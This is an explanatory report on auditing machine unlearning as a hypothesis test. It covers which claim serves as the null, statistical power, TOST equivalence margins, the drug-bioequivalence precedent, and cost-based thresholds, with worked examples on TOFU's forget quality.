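# Machine Unlearning Verification as a Hypothesis Test: Nulls, Power, Sample Size and the Cost of Errors

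## Machine unlearning and the two ways an audit can be wrong

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training data's influence from a trained machine-learning model. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, though researchers had worked on the same problem for a simpler family of models years earlier, under the name "decremental learning". An organisation that unlearns data generally wants to assure a customer, a court or a regulator that the data no longer influences the model, and an auditor has to decide whether to believe this. Because the evidence is always partial, the auditor may pass a model that is still influenced by the data, or may accuse an organisation that did remove the influence.

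### Why people want data out of a model

The usual motive for unlearning is privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right, with exceptions, to have organisations erase their personal data, and California and China have similar rules. Lin and colleagues cite 3.2 million deletion requests to Google alone between 2014 and 2019. Regulators have started to check how organisations handle such requests. In 2025, 32 European authorities examined 764 organisations through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The law firm Reed Smith, in *EDPB report on the right to erasure*, concluded from the findings that many fall short.

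Lawyers have not settled whether a right to erase a record extends to a model trained on that record. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the disagreement. Juliussen and coauthors hold that Article 17 supports a demand for full retraining. The French authority, the CNIL, has written that retraining costs so much that an organisation may in principle refuse.

Rights holders also want copyrighted works out of models, and *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) lists toxic content and hazardous knowledge as further targets for language models. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) warn that such requests conflate removal, which takes the influence of specific training examples out of the model, with suppression, which stops the model from producing certain outputs. A developer could drop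 every in-copyright picture of Spiderman from the training data and still get a model that draws Spiderman, because the model generalises from the remaining data. So a model can pass a valid test for removal and still produce what the complainant objected to. Statistical audits of unlearning mostly test removal, by checking whether particular records left a trace in the model.

### Why deleting the files is not enough

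A trained model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts from random values, adjusts them to improve predictions on a small batch of examples, and repeats this many times. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, an expert report for the EDPB, points out that a single record's effect continues through the rest of training, because every later adjustment starts from numbers that the record has already shifted.

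Erasing the original file afterwards doesn't change those numbers. The EDPB took the same view in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), writing that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even when nobody designed the model to reproduce it. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, note that someone who can only query a model can often detect traces of the data through membership inference, a test of whether a given example was in the training data.

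An inspector can check whether a row has been deleted from a database by searching for it, but a model has no rows to search. Lin and colleagues treat this as the basic difficulty of enforcement, because it means unlearning can be verified only probabilistically.

### Retraining and its substitutes

The sure way to get a model free of some data is to train a new one without them. Call the data to be forgotten the *forget set* and the rest of the training data the *retain set*. Three models then matter:

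- the *original model*, trained on all the data, before any unlearning;
- the *retrained model*, trained from scratch on the retain set only;
- the *unlearned model*, which the provider presents as having forgotten the forget set.

Exact unlearning produces a model that is statistically the same as a retrained one. Full retraining does this by definition. SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), described in the survey of verification methods *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), takes less computation. The developer splits the training data into shards in advance, trains a sub-model on each, and combines the sub-models into the finished system. To delete data, the developer retrains only the sub-model whose shard held it. The saving depends on how the deleted data is distributed. If the forget set is scattered across all the shards, SISA takes as much computation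 as retraining everything (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024, *Are we making progress in unlearning?*).

Approximate unlearning starts from the original model and edits it. The developer might continue training on the retain set and hope that the influence of the forget set fades. Gradient ascent on the forget set is more direct, because it changes the parameters to make predictions on those examples worse. Other methods estimate the forget set's contribution from the curvature of the training error and subtract it. In the 2023 competition that Triantafillou and colleagues report on, nearly 1,200 teams wrote such algorithms for a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. The organisers capped the running time at roughly a fifth of what retraining would take. Some approximate methods, known as certified unlearning, have a mathematical bound on how far their results can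 differ from those of retraining. Many have no such bound, and Graßhoff and colleagues find that approximate methods may leave residues and that no standard mechanism exists for checking.

The retrained model is the natural standard for comparison, but using it raises two difficulties. A provider that had already retrained would simply deploy that model instead of unlearning. Retraining also has no single correct result, because training depends on random choices, such as the starting values and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed controls these choices, so retraining on identical data with different seeds gives different parameters. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore train many original models under different seeds, apply unlearning to each one, retrain many others from scratch, and measure how easily the two groups can be told apart.

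### Who checks, and with what access

Xue and colleagues name three parties. The data owner asks for the removal, the provider carries it out, and the auditor judges the result. One person can hold two roles, as when the data owner also does the audit. Lin and colleagues give two reasons for not leaving the audit to the provider. Outsiders cannot see whether the provider removed anything, and unlearning tends to reduce accuracy, which costs money. They cite the photo app Everalbum and the face-recognition company Clearview AI, which both kept personal data after explicit requests to delete it.

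What an auditor can find out depends heavily on access. An auditor with the least access can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer could. Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, designed their test for users in that position, and it requires that the provider cannot tell which user is asking. An auditor with the weights can also take measurements such as how strongly the parameters respond to a supposedly forgotten example. An auditor who also has the original model can compare the model before and after unlearning, but this access creates a risk, since Graßhoff and colleagues report attacks that used both models to reconstruct the deleted data. Under some schemes the provider hands over training logs, which the auditor replays step by step.

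An auditor is in the strongest position when it can rerun training. In Sarmasarkar and colleagues' design, the auditor repeats both training and unlearning on datasets it chooses, and knows the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) uses a milder version, with fixed code, fixed cuts of the data and several random seeds, and says an appointed auditor can realistically arrange this. That seems realistic for a model that trains in hours. For the largest language models, even one retraining is often prohibitively expensive, so a regulator seems unlikely to get several.

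According to Xue and colleagues, tests that rely on a model's outputs suit commercial services but lack formal guarantees. Methods with guarantees generally need weights or logs, which companies rarely share.

### A hypothesis test from scratch

A hypothesis test is a rule, fixed in advance, for turning data into one of two verdicts. Suppose a publisher demands that a provider remove an unpublished manuscript from its language model, and the provider says it has done so. An auditor who can only query the model writes 20 questions, each pairing a real sentence from the manuscript with an altered copy, and asks the model which is real. If the two can't be told apart without having seen the manuscript, a model trained without it can only guess, and will get about 10 right.

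The *null hypothesis* is the claim that stands unless the evidence against it is strong enough. Here it is the provider's claim that each answer has a 50% chance of being right. The *alternative hypothesis* is that the manuscript left a trace, which makes the chance higher. The *test statistic* is the quantity the auditor computes from the data, here the number of right answers. The *threshold* is the lowest number of right answers at which she rejects the null.

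To set the threshold, she first decides how often she can tolerate rejecting a true null. This rate is the *significance level*, usually 5%. Under the null, all 1,048,576 possible patterns of right and wrong answers are equally likely, and 21,700 of them contain 15 or more right answers, a probability of 2.1%. For 14 or more, the probability is 5.8%, which is above 5%, so she rejects the null only if at least 15 answers are right.

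The *p-value* is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the model gets 16 answers right, the p-value is 0.6%, which is below 5%, so the auditor rejects the provider's claim. If the model got 14 right, the p-value would be 5.8% and the auditor would not reject the claim.

The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects the null when a stated alternative is true, here that the model retains the manuscript. Power depends on how strong a trace that alternative assumes. If the trace is strong enough for the model to answer 80% of such questions correctly, the test has a power of 80% (the match is a coincidence) and misses the trace one time in five. If the trace is fainter and the model answers 60% correctly, the power drops to 13% with the same questions and threshold, and the auditor misses the trace about seven times in eight.

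A failure to reject may mean that the model has forgotten, or only that the test had too little power. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) makes this point about unlearning research in general, noting that an ordinary test for a difference can give a non-significant result even when two methods are not meaningfully equivalent. It helps when researchers publish the relevant numbers together. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, reports 600 paired observations, a 5% significance level, and power above 95% to detect a 30% relative reduction in its outcome measure.

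Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. With the same 20 questions:

| Right answers needed to reject | Chance of rejecting a model that only guesses | Chance of passing a model that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 15 | 2.1% | 19.6% |
| 17 | 0.1% | 58.9% |

Only better evidence, such as more questions or more telling ones, brings both columns down together.

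The test statistic can also be a scaled difference between two groups of models. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* takes the gap in average error on the deleted data between models trained without those data and models trained with them, and divides it by the spread within the two groups. A value near zero means that the two groups' errors overlap. Threshold and power work the same way as they do for a count.

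At a significance level of 5%, an honest provider has at most a 5% chance of being rejected. This is often misread as meaning that 95% of rejections are correct. Suppose the publisher's auditor tests 100 providers, of whom 90 have truly removed the manuscript and 10 have kept it at the 80% strength. With the threshold at 15, she will reject about 2 of the 90 and about 8 of the 10, so roughly one in five of her accusations will be against an honest provider.

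### False certification and false accusation

An audit has two possible truths and two possible verdicts, which makes four outcomes:

| | The auditor accepts the claim of forgetting | The auditor rejects the claim of forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has forgotten** | Correct acceptance | **False accusation** |
| **The model has not forgotten** | **False certification** | Correct rejection |

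Rejecting a true null is a type I error, or false positive, and failing to reject a false null is a type II error, or false negative. These names can mislead in unlearning because they depend on which claim a researcher picks as the null, and researchers disagree about that. Sommer and colleagues' null is that the provider deleted the data, so their type I error is a false accusation and their type II error is a false certification. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) also tests in this direction, so rejecting the null means that the model has retained information. Lin and colleagues do too, but call the errors "false alarm" and "missed detection".

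Triantafillou and colleagues instead take as their null that the model was trained on all the data and then unlearned, and as their alternative that it was trained on the retain set alone. A type I error in their paper mistakes an unlearned model for a retrained one, which is closer to a false certification. Power is the chance of catching a provider who kept the data in Sommer and colleagues' test, but it becomes the chance of clearing a provider who really removed the data when the hypotheses are reversed. A reader who takes a 1% "false positive rate" from one paper to another may therefore apply it to the opposite error. From here on, this report uses "false certification" and "false accusation" instead of "type I" and "type II" error.

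## Which claim is the null hypothesis

A significance level limits only the probability of rejecting a true null. The choice of null therefore determines which error the audit controls, while the probability of the other error depends on the strength of the evidence.

### Who has to prove what

If the null is "the model has forgotten", the auditor has to prove that it hasn't. The 5% level limits the rate of false accusations but not the rate of false certifications, and the weaker the test, the more providers pass it. Suppose the publisher's auditor from the last section could ask only four questions instead of 20. A model that is guessing gets all four right one time in 16, or 6.25%. That is above 5%, so no set of answers would let her reject the null, and every provider would pass, including one that had done nothing.

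If the null is "the model has not forgotten", the provider has to prove success, and the 5% limit applies to false certification. The auditor has to decide how much remaining knowledge counts as not having forgotten. Suppose she sets the threshold at 60% correct answers or more. With 20 questions, she can reject the null only if the model gets seven or fewer right, which a model with exactly 60% accuracy does 2.1% of the time. But a model that has forgotten, and guesses with 50% accuracy, gets seven or fewer right only 13% of the time, so about seven in eight honest providers would be denied a certificate.

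The choice of null changes the provider's incentives during the audit. If the null is that the data was unlearned, a provider that failed to unlearn it does best by restricting access and limiting queries. A provider that wants the certificate has a reason to offer more queries, more models and better measurements if the null is that the data was not unlearned.

Sommer and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that the server has deleted the data. They fix the rate of false accusations they will tolerate, then judge the test by its power, which they describe as the user's confidence that the server has deleted the data. That description fits only a test with high power. Their test can reach high power because users plant a strong artificial trace in their data before handing it over.

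Triantafillou and colleagues reverse the wording, with "unlearned" as the null and "retrained" as the alternative, but this does not move the burden of proof to the provider. Neither hypothesis is that forgetting failed, and if the unlearning worked perfectly, both describe the same distribution of models. The researchers used the two error rates to estimate how far apart the unlearned and retrained models are, not to reach a verdict on the null, and their formulas treat the two rates alike. Because a weak attack's failure to separate the groups is little evidence of good unlearning, they kept the strongest attack they had tried for each example.

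In *K-Bench* the null is, in effect, that an unlearning intervention changed nothing. The test pairs each query's outcome with and without the intervention and uses only the queries where the two differ. To reject the null, the developer has to show only that the intervention had some effect, and a model can meet that standard while keeping most of what it learned. For the retained material, where the developer hopes for no change, the same null favours the developer.

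### TOFU's forget quality

The consequences are easiest to see in *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language models in which failing to reject the null counts as success. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned existing language models on the whole collection. The task is to make these models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, so the forget sets contain 40, 200 or 400 questions. Because the authors don't exist, the models could have learned about them only from this fine-tuning. A copy of the same language model, fine-tuned on only the remaining authors, serves as the retrained model.

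For each question in the forget set, the benchmark computes a *truth ratio*:

R = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(right answer)^(1/length)

P is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and length is the number of tokens (words or word pieces) in it. Taking the root keeps length alone from making an answer look unlikely. The average is over five wrong answers, such as one that calls a writer of historical fiction a romance novelist. The right answer is paraphrased because the model may have memorised the exact wording. The ratio is low if the model retains what it learned about the author, and near 1 if it does not favour the right answer over the wrong ones.

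Each model thus produces one truth ratio per question, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the two collections. For every possible value x, take the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are at most x, and the same share for the reference. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares at any x. Maini and colleagues chose this test because the usual alternatives compare only averages or medians, and two models can agree on those while their ratios are spread quite differently. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the conversion to a p-value for samples of n and m:

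p = 2 × Σ (−1)^(k−1) × exp(−2k²λ²), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …, with λ = D × √(nm/(n+m))

When both samples contain n questions and p is small, the first term is nearly the whole sum, and the formula reduces to the one in *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026):

p ≈ 2 × exp(−n × D²)

*Forget quality* is the p-value of a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose null hypothesis is that the two distributions are the same. Maini and colleagues read a high p-value as strong forgetting, with 0.05 as the customary threshold. With n samples from each distribution, p = 0.05 corresponds to a distance D of about √(3.69/n) between them, and any smaller distance passes.

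| Authors to forget | Questions | Gap at which p reaches 5% | p-value for a gap of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.0007 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.0000002 |

So a model whose truth ratios differ from the reference by 0.20 passes easily on the small forget set and fails by a wide margin on the large one. The 5% is also only approximate, because the test assumes independent samples. Both models answer the same questions, and each group of 20 questions is about one author.

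The main finding in *TOFU*, which was negative, still holds. On the 40-question forget set, none of the four unlearning methods reached a p-value of 0.05, even after ten epochs, and a rejection is still valid when the test has low power. Low power becomes a problem when later researchers report that a method passed the test.

Treating the p-value as a measure of how much a model has forgotten is a further mistake. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) interprets a higher p-value as "more complete forgetting". But if two independent samples come from the same distribution, the p-value is about as likely to be near 0.2 as near 0.9, so a perfect unlearning method would get both high and low scores by chance.

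Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) note in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* that their results depend on sample size. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and shifts its internal activations whenever a question resembles the material to forget. Its forget quality was 0.77 on the 40-question set and 0.0014 on the 200-question set. Every method scored lower on the larger set, which they attribute partly to the larger sample's greater statistical power. They describe forget quality as measuring "detectability rather than magnitude".

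Running the formula backwards confirms their point. A score of 0.77 from 40 questions corresponds to a gap of about 0.15, and a score of 0.0014 from 200 questions to a gap of about 0.19. The model moved a little further from the reference, but a gap of 0.19 on the smaller set would still have scored about 0.47 and passed. Their control condition, which uses the same trigger but instructs the model to refuse, shows the effect more clearly. Its score fell from 0.003 on the smaller set to 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ on the larger one, although the gap was about 0.4 on both.

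A broken model can also pass. In the same experiments, a rival method reached 0.58 on the 40-question set, although a classifier rated its model's answers as largely gibberish. The model passed because its truth ratios happened to resemble the reference's.

Researchers still use the metric widely. Turani and colleagues rank their method against its competitors on forget quality despite their own caveat. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares methods by whether they clear the threshold and credits one with "near-significant" forget quality, although a significant result in this test counts against the method. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) criticises the metric on different grounds, showing that the score depends heavily on whether the original or the paraphrased answer is treated as correct.

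More data does not fix the problem with the null of "no difference", because a very powerful test will detect differences unrelated to the forget set. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) makes this argument about the strict definition of unlearning, which requires the unlearned and retrained models to have identical distributions. An honestly retrained model can fail to meet this definition if it was trained with a different procedure. The paper suggests a better null, "the model matches some way of retraining without the forget set", and calls a practical test of it an open problem.

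### Equivalence testing

Equivalence testing puts the burden on the party that claims sameness, and it says in advance how much difference is tolerable. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, set out the procedure for comparing two training methods. Applied to an unlearned model and its reference, it goes like this:

1. Choose a measurement, such as accuracy on the forget set, and call the true difference between the unlearned model and the reference Δ.
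2. Fix the equivalence margin δ, the largest difference that still counts as forgotten, before collecting the data.
3. Take as the null that Δ lies at or beyond the margin in either direction, so Δ ≤ −δ or Δ ≥ δ.
4. Estimate the difference and its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary if the auditor repeated the whole exercise.
5. Test the two halves of the null separately, each at 5%. The first test asks whether the estimate is far enough above −δ, the second whether it is far enough below δ.
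6. Certify only if both tests reject.

Statisticians call this the *two one-sided tests* procedure, or TOST. The auditor can reach the same decision more simply by drawing the 90% confidence interval around the estimated difference and certifying if the whole interval lies between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test is run at the 5% level, which leaves 5% outside the interval on each side. The risk of a false certificate is still at most 5% with two tests (approximately, when the auditor has to estimate the standard error), because the true difference can't lie beyond both ends of the margin at once. If it lies beyond the upper end, for example, a false certificate requires the upper test to reject wrongly.

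The null hypothesis has to be "differs by at least the margin" because no finite amount of data can reject "differs". An interval around an estimate, however narrow, always contains some values other than zero. But data can rule out differences above a given size, and the margin sets that size.

The test needs a lower bound on attack scores as well as an upper one, because a model can forget too much. When Turani and colleagues ran five membership inference attacks against their method, four of the scores fell from about 1.00 to about 0.25, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. An attacker who knows of the defence can reverse the guesses and score about 0.75. A one-sided check for "no better than chance" would have passed this model even though it still revealed which examples were in the forget set.

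Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. An estimated difference of 1 point with a standard error of 2 gives an interval from about −2.3 to 4.3, so the model passes. With a standard error of 4, the same estimate gives −5.6 to 7.6, and the auditor can't certify the model. She can't conclude that unlearning failed either, because zero lies well inside the interval. Forget quality counts this inconclusive result as a success. An estimate of 10 points with a standard error of 2 gives 6.7 to 13.3, which is entirely outside the margin and is evidence of failure.

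How many observations does this take? Suppose the auditor measures both models on matched items, that the differences between paired results have a standard deviation of 13 points, and that she wants an 80% chance of certifying a model whose true difference from the reference is zero. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, so she certifies when the estimate is within 5 − 1.645 × SE of zero. An estimate falls within 1.282 standard errors of the truth 80% of the time. She therefore needs 5 points to cover 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927 standard errors, which means a standard error of at most 1.71. Since the standard error is 13/√n,

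n ≥ (13 × 2.927 / 5)² ≈ 58 pairs.

Without pairing, and with the same standard deviation in each group, the required number doubles to about 116 per group. With pairing, halving the margin from 5 points to 2.5 quadruples the number from 58 to about 232 pairs. Even at the 5-point margin, 58 pairs are enough only if forgetting is perfect. If the unlearned model really differs by 2 points, which is well inside that margin, the auditor needs about 117 pairs for the same 80% chance.

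Knopov and Shvai began with a failed experiment of this kind. Knopov had compared two ways of training an image model, with two training runs each, and found their scores within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. The equivalence margin was 0.01, yet TOST gave a p-value of 0.33. They later calculated that two runs per method had about a 3% chance of certifying equivalence, and that an 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method even if the methods were identical. Knopov could pay for more runs, but an auditor of a large language model often can't, and an honest provider can then fail to be certified because the test has too little power.

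### The precedent in drug regulation

Medicines regulators faced the same choice when they had to decide whether a generic drug delivers the same dose to the bloodstream as the original. If the null were "no difference", a manufacturer could win approval with a trial too small to detect one. In 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead recommended two one-sided tests. Under an older FDA *Guidance for Industry*, the company computes a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' average levels in the body, and the interval should usually fall between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetric for a ratio because 0.8 is 1 divided by 1.25.

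Regulators still use this approach. The FDA finalized its *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026) in May. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M13A Guideline on bioequivalence for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms* (2024) took effect in January 2025. The draft of this international guideline, as quoted in the forum post *ICH M13A*, has the same range of 80% to 125%.

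Two features of the system also apply to unlearning. The company that wants approval pays for a trial large enough to earn it, and it doesn't choose the margin after seeing the results. A third feature applies less easily, because anyone running a drug trial can buy the original drug, while an auditor of unlearning may have no retrained model to compare with.

### Equivalence tests in unlearning research

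Unlearning researchers have only recently taken up TOST. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* uses it to test whether it matters which weights an unlearning method may change. The researchers made image classifiers forget one class at a time by updating either the weights that a popular method selects, an equally large random selection, or all of them. They then measured how often they could still recognise the forgotten class from the model's internal features. With ten classes of images, the rates for the three versions were 93.2%, 93.9% and 93.6%, which were equivalent within 5 points under TOST, compared with 41.5% for the retrained model.

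So the test certified that the three versions were equivalent to one another, though all three were about 52 points away from having forgotten. An equivalence certificate is useful in an audit only if the reader knows which reference was used.

On a harder dataset, the researchers tested ten of the 100 classes and reported three of the four comparisons on this measure as inconclusive. They put the standard deviation at about 13 points and estimated that 80% power would require roughly 40 classes. That looks too low. About 42 classes would give each one-sided test an 80% chance of succeeding, but certification requires both to succeed, and with 40 classes and a true difference of zero they do so only about 57% of the time. With ten classes and the same standard deviation, the interval extends about 7.5 points each way, so even an observed difference of zero would not have been enough for certification.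 The comparison that passed was between two selections of nearly the same weights, whose results presumably rise and fall together.

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, come closer to an audit. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on translated Dutch literature, unlearned some of the authors and books, and had another language model judge how closely the output resembled the source texts, from 0 to 1. Their reference was the model before fine-tuning, which they already had. The margin was 0.1, half a step on the judge's five-level scale. They conclude that unlearning greatly reduces the similarity, but not to its level before fine-tuning.

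When the test can't establish equivalence, they interpret the result as a remaining difference from the baseline, which TOST doesn't justify. A failed equivalence test may be inconclusive, just as a failed difference test may be. To show that a trace remains, the auditor needs an interval that excludes zero, and to show that the trace is too large, one that lies entirely outside the margin.

### Is the margin arbitrary, and is there a reference?

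Critics can fairly say that equivalence testing moves the whole dispute into the choice of δ. A provider will argue for 10 points and a privacy advocate for 1, and there is no mathematical proof that either is right. Researchers who use TOST also disagree about how to choose the margin. *Gradient Concentration* sets it near the variation between random seeds, on the grounds that anything smaller is indistinguishable from noise. Knopov and Shvai chose the smallest gain that would justify adopting a more complicated method, and insist that this is a judgement about consequences rather than about what a test can detect.

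The second principle seems better for an audit, because the noise in training has no particular relation to the harm that a remaining trace can do. But if training is very noisy, a margin based on harm may be too tight for any practical audit to certify anyone.

Still, a test has an implicit margin even if the auditor doesn't set one. Forget quality allows a gap of 0.30 for two authors and 0.10 for twenty. Those figures follow from the number of questions, and nobody chose them for their effect on privacy. An explicit margin stays the same when the forget set grows, and people can debate it before the test. Knopov and Shvai also recommend publishing the confidence interval alongside the margin, so a reader who finds 5 points too generous can check whether the model would have passed at 3.

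The missing reference is a harder problem, and sometimes there is more than one valid reference. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) considers two models trained on the same data in different orders. When the developer unlearns by gradient ascent, the models' behaviour diverges exponentially fast, and after enough steps they can't both be within a fixed tolerance of the same retrained model. A provider could then fail the audit because of the order of its training data.

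This objection applies to both placements of the null, though. Forget quality also needs a reference model, as TOST does, and "the model has forgotten" is no easier to define as a null than as an alternative. In some audits the right reference value is known without any retraining. On the publisher's questions, for example, a model that never saw the manuscript gets 50% right, provided it can't tell the real sentences from the altered ones. The auditor can then test whether the unlearned model's accuracy is within, say, 10 points of 50%. For an 80% chance of certifying a model that only guesses, she would need about 214 questions rather than 20.

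## What each error costs and how the costs set the threshold

The null determines which error rate an audit caps, but not how low the cap should be. Most researchers use 5% out of habit. A better threshold would depend on how much harm each error does and how often providers' claims are false.

### Capping an error or minimising a cost

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the standard method in 1933. The auditor caps the probability of one error, then looks for the test that makes the other error least often while respecting the cap. They proved that when both hypotheses are fully specified, the best test compares a *likelihood ratio* with a threshold:

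likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the model has not forgotten) ÷ P(evidence if the model has forgotten)

In the publisher's audit, a model that has forgotten the manuscript gets half of the 20 questions right, and a model that kept it gets 80% right. Each right answer is therefore 1.6 times as probable from the second model (0.8 ÷ 0.5), and each wrong answer 0.4 times as probable (0.2 ÷ 0.5). For k right answers,

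likelihood ratio = 1.6^k × 0.4^(20−k)

The ratio is 0.18 for 12 right answers, 0.74 for 13, 2.95 for 14 and 11.8 for 15. Each extra right answer quadruples it, so a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to a threshold on the number of right answers. If the auditor caps the false accusation rate at 5%, she refuses to certify at 15 or more right answers, as before, and the false certification rate is 19.6%. If she caps the false certification rate at 5% instead, she refuses at 13 or more. The false certification rate then falls to 3.2%, and the false accusation rate rises to 13.2%.

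Unlearning researchers mostly follow the Neyman-Pearson approach. Sarmasarkar and colleagues, for example, limit the rate of false accusations, in which their auditor wrongly finds that an algorithm has broken its claimed guarantee. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* uses a *trade-off function*, which gives the lowest false certification rate any test could achieve at each false accusation rate. An auditor can use this curve to see how much tolerating more false accusations could reduce false certifications, but she needs some other basis for choosing a point on it.

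The Bayes approach takes the reason from costs. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the model has not forgotten. Certifying it costs p × (cost of false certification) on average, and refusing it costs (1 − p) × (cost of false accusation). The auditor should refuse when the first amount is larger, which means when

p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of false accusation ÷ cost of false certification

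By Bayes' theorem, the left side equals the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds before the test, which are P(not forgotten) ÷ P(forgotten). Moving those odds to the other side gives the rule. Refuse the claim when

likelihood ratio > [P(forgotten) × cost of false accusation] ÷ [P(not forgotten) × cost of false certification]

The two probabilities on the right are the *priors*, and the share of claims that are false is the *base rate*.

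Suppose 20% of claims are false and a false certification costs ten times as much as a false accusation. The threshold for the likelihood ratio is then (0.8 × 1) ÷ (0.2 × 10) = 0.4. Any likelihood ratio below 1 favours the provider, so the auditor will refuse some claims that the evidence supports by up to 2.5 to 1. She refuses them because, with these costs, she should certify only if the probability that the claim is false is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. That probability starts at 20%, and mildly favourable evidence doesn't lower it enough.

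With the publisher's 20 questions, the ratio first exceeds 0.4 at 13 right answers. The table counts costs in units of one false accusation.

| Right answers needed to refuse | False accusation rate | False certification rate | Average cost per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25.2% | 1.0% | 22 |
| 13 | 13.2% | 3.2% | 17 |
| 14 | 5.8% | 8.7% | 22 |
| 15 | 2.1% | 19.6% | 41 |

The conventional threshold of 15 costs more than twice as much as the best one. Without a test, certifying everyone would cost the equivalent of 200 false accusations per 100 claims, and refusing everyone would cost 80. Compared with refusing everyone, asking the 20 questions and using the best threshold saves the equivalent of 63 false accusations per 100 claims, which is also the most that asking them should cost.

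This approach requires numbers the auditor doesn't have. The 80% is an assumption about how strong a trace would be, and the likelihoods in a real audit are harder to pin down than in a quiz with known odds. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds that the field still lacks a verification method that is both accurate and broadly applicable. The base rate is no easier to estimate. Many organisations fall short on erasure in general, according to Reed Smith's reading of the European review, but that is little help in estimating how many claims about models are false.

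### What a pass is worth

A customer who reads a certificate wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, which differs from the false certification rate. Take a test with a 5% false accusation rate and a 20% false certification rate, and suppose again that 20% of claims are false. Of 100 claims, 76 of the 80 true ones pass, as do 4 of the 20 false ones. The test therefore issues 80 certificates, of which 4, or 5%, are wrong.

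If half of all claims are true, the same test passes 47.5 true claims and 10 false ones per 100, so 17% of its certificates are wrong.

| Share of claims that are false | Share of certificates that are wrong | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 54% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 50% | 17% | 6% |
| 80% | 46% | 2% |

A pass always divides the odds that the claim is false by the same factor, here 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75, so the odds after a pass depend equally on the odds before it. If false certification costs ten times as much as false accusation, the auditor can accept a chance of up to 9% that a certificate is wrong. This test achieves that only if the base rate of false claims is below about 32%. Above that, she should refuse even a provider that passed, or test it again. At a base rate of 50%, a second pass on independent evidence would lower the chance that the claim is false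 from 17% to about 4%. Repeating the same questions would not, because the model would probably give the same answers.

The right-hand column extends the earlier point about accusations against honest providers, which become the majority when 95% of claims are true.

### The costs behind a 5% level

An auditor who uses the 5% level without thinking about costs still acts as if she had chosen some. To find the implied cost ratio, take the likelihood ratios on either side of her threshold and run the Bayes rule backwards:

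cost of false accusation ÷ cost of false certification = threshold × P(not forgotten) ÷ P(forgotten)

With 20 questions, a test at the 5% level refuses certification when the likelihood ratio is 11.8 or more and certifies when it is 2.95 or less. If 20% of claims are false, this policy is best only when a false accusation is between 0.74 and 2.95 times as bad as a false certification. An auditor who thinks a false certification is ten times as bad as a false accusation should therefore use a different threshold.

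The implied ratio also changes with the amount of evidence. With 100 questions, the 5% level leads to refusal at 59 right answers. A model that only guesses is nearly 19,000 times as likely to get exactly 59 right as a model that is right 80% of the time. Refusing such a model makes sense only if a false certification is at least 75,000 times as costly as a false accusation, and surely nobody who chooses the 5% level intends that ratio. An auditor who worries about fainter traces may have good reason to refuse at 59, but she should then compute the ratio for a fainter trace. When evidence is plentiful, letting both error rates fall is better than holding one of them at 5%.

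### When nobody knows the base rate

The *minimax* rule requires no priors. The auditor picks the threshold that minimizes her worst-case average cost per claim. That average is the false accusation rate times the cost of a false accusation if every claim is true, and the false certification rate times the cost of a false certification if every claim is false. At any other base rate it lies between these two amounts, so the worst case is the larger of them.

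At the 10 to 1 cost ratio, a threshold of 13 gives an expected cost of 0.13 for a model that should pass and 0.32 for one that should fail. A threshold of 12 gives 0.25 and 0.10, and 11 gives 0.41 and 0.03. The larger of the two costs is lowest at a threshold of 12, where it is 0.25, so she refuses any model with 12 or more right answers. In theory she can reduce it to 0.20 by randomly refusing 56% of the models that score exactly 12, but few providers would accept a verdict decided by chance.

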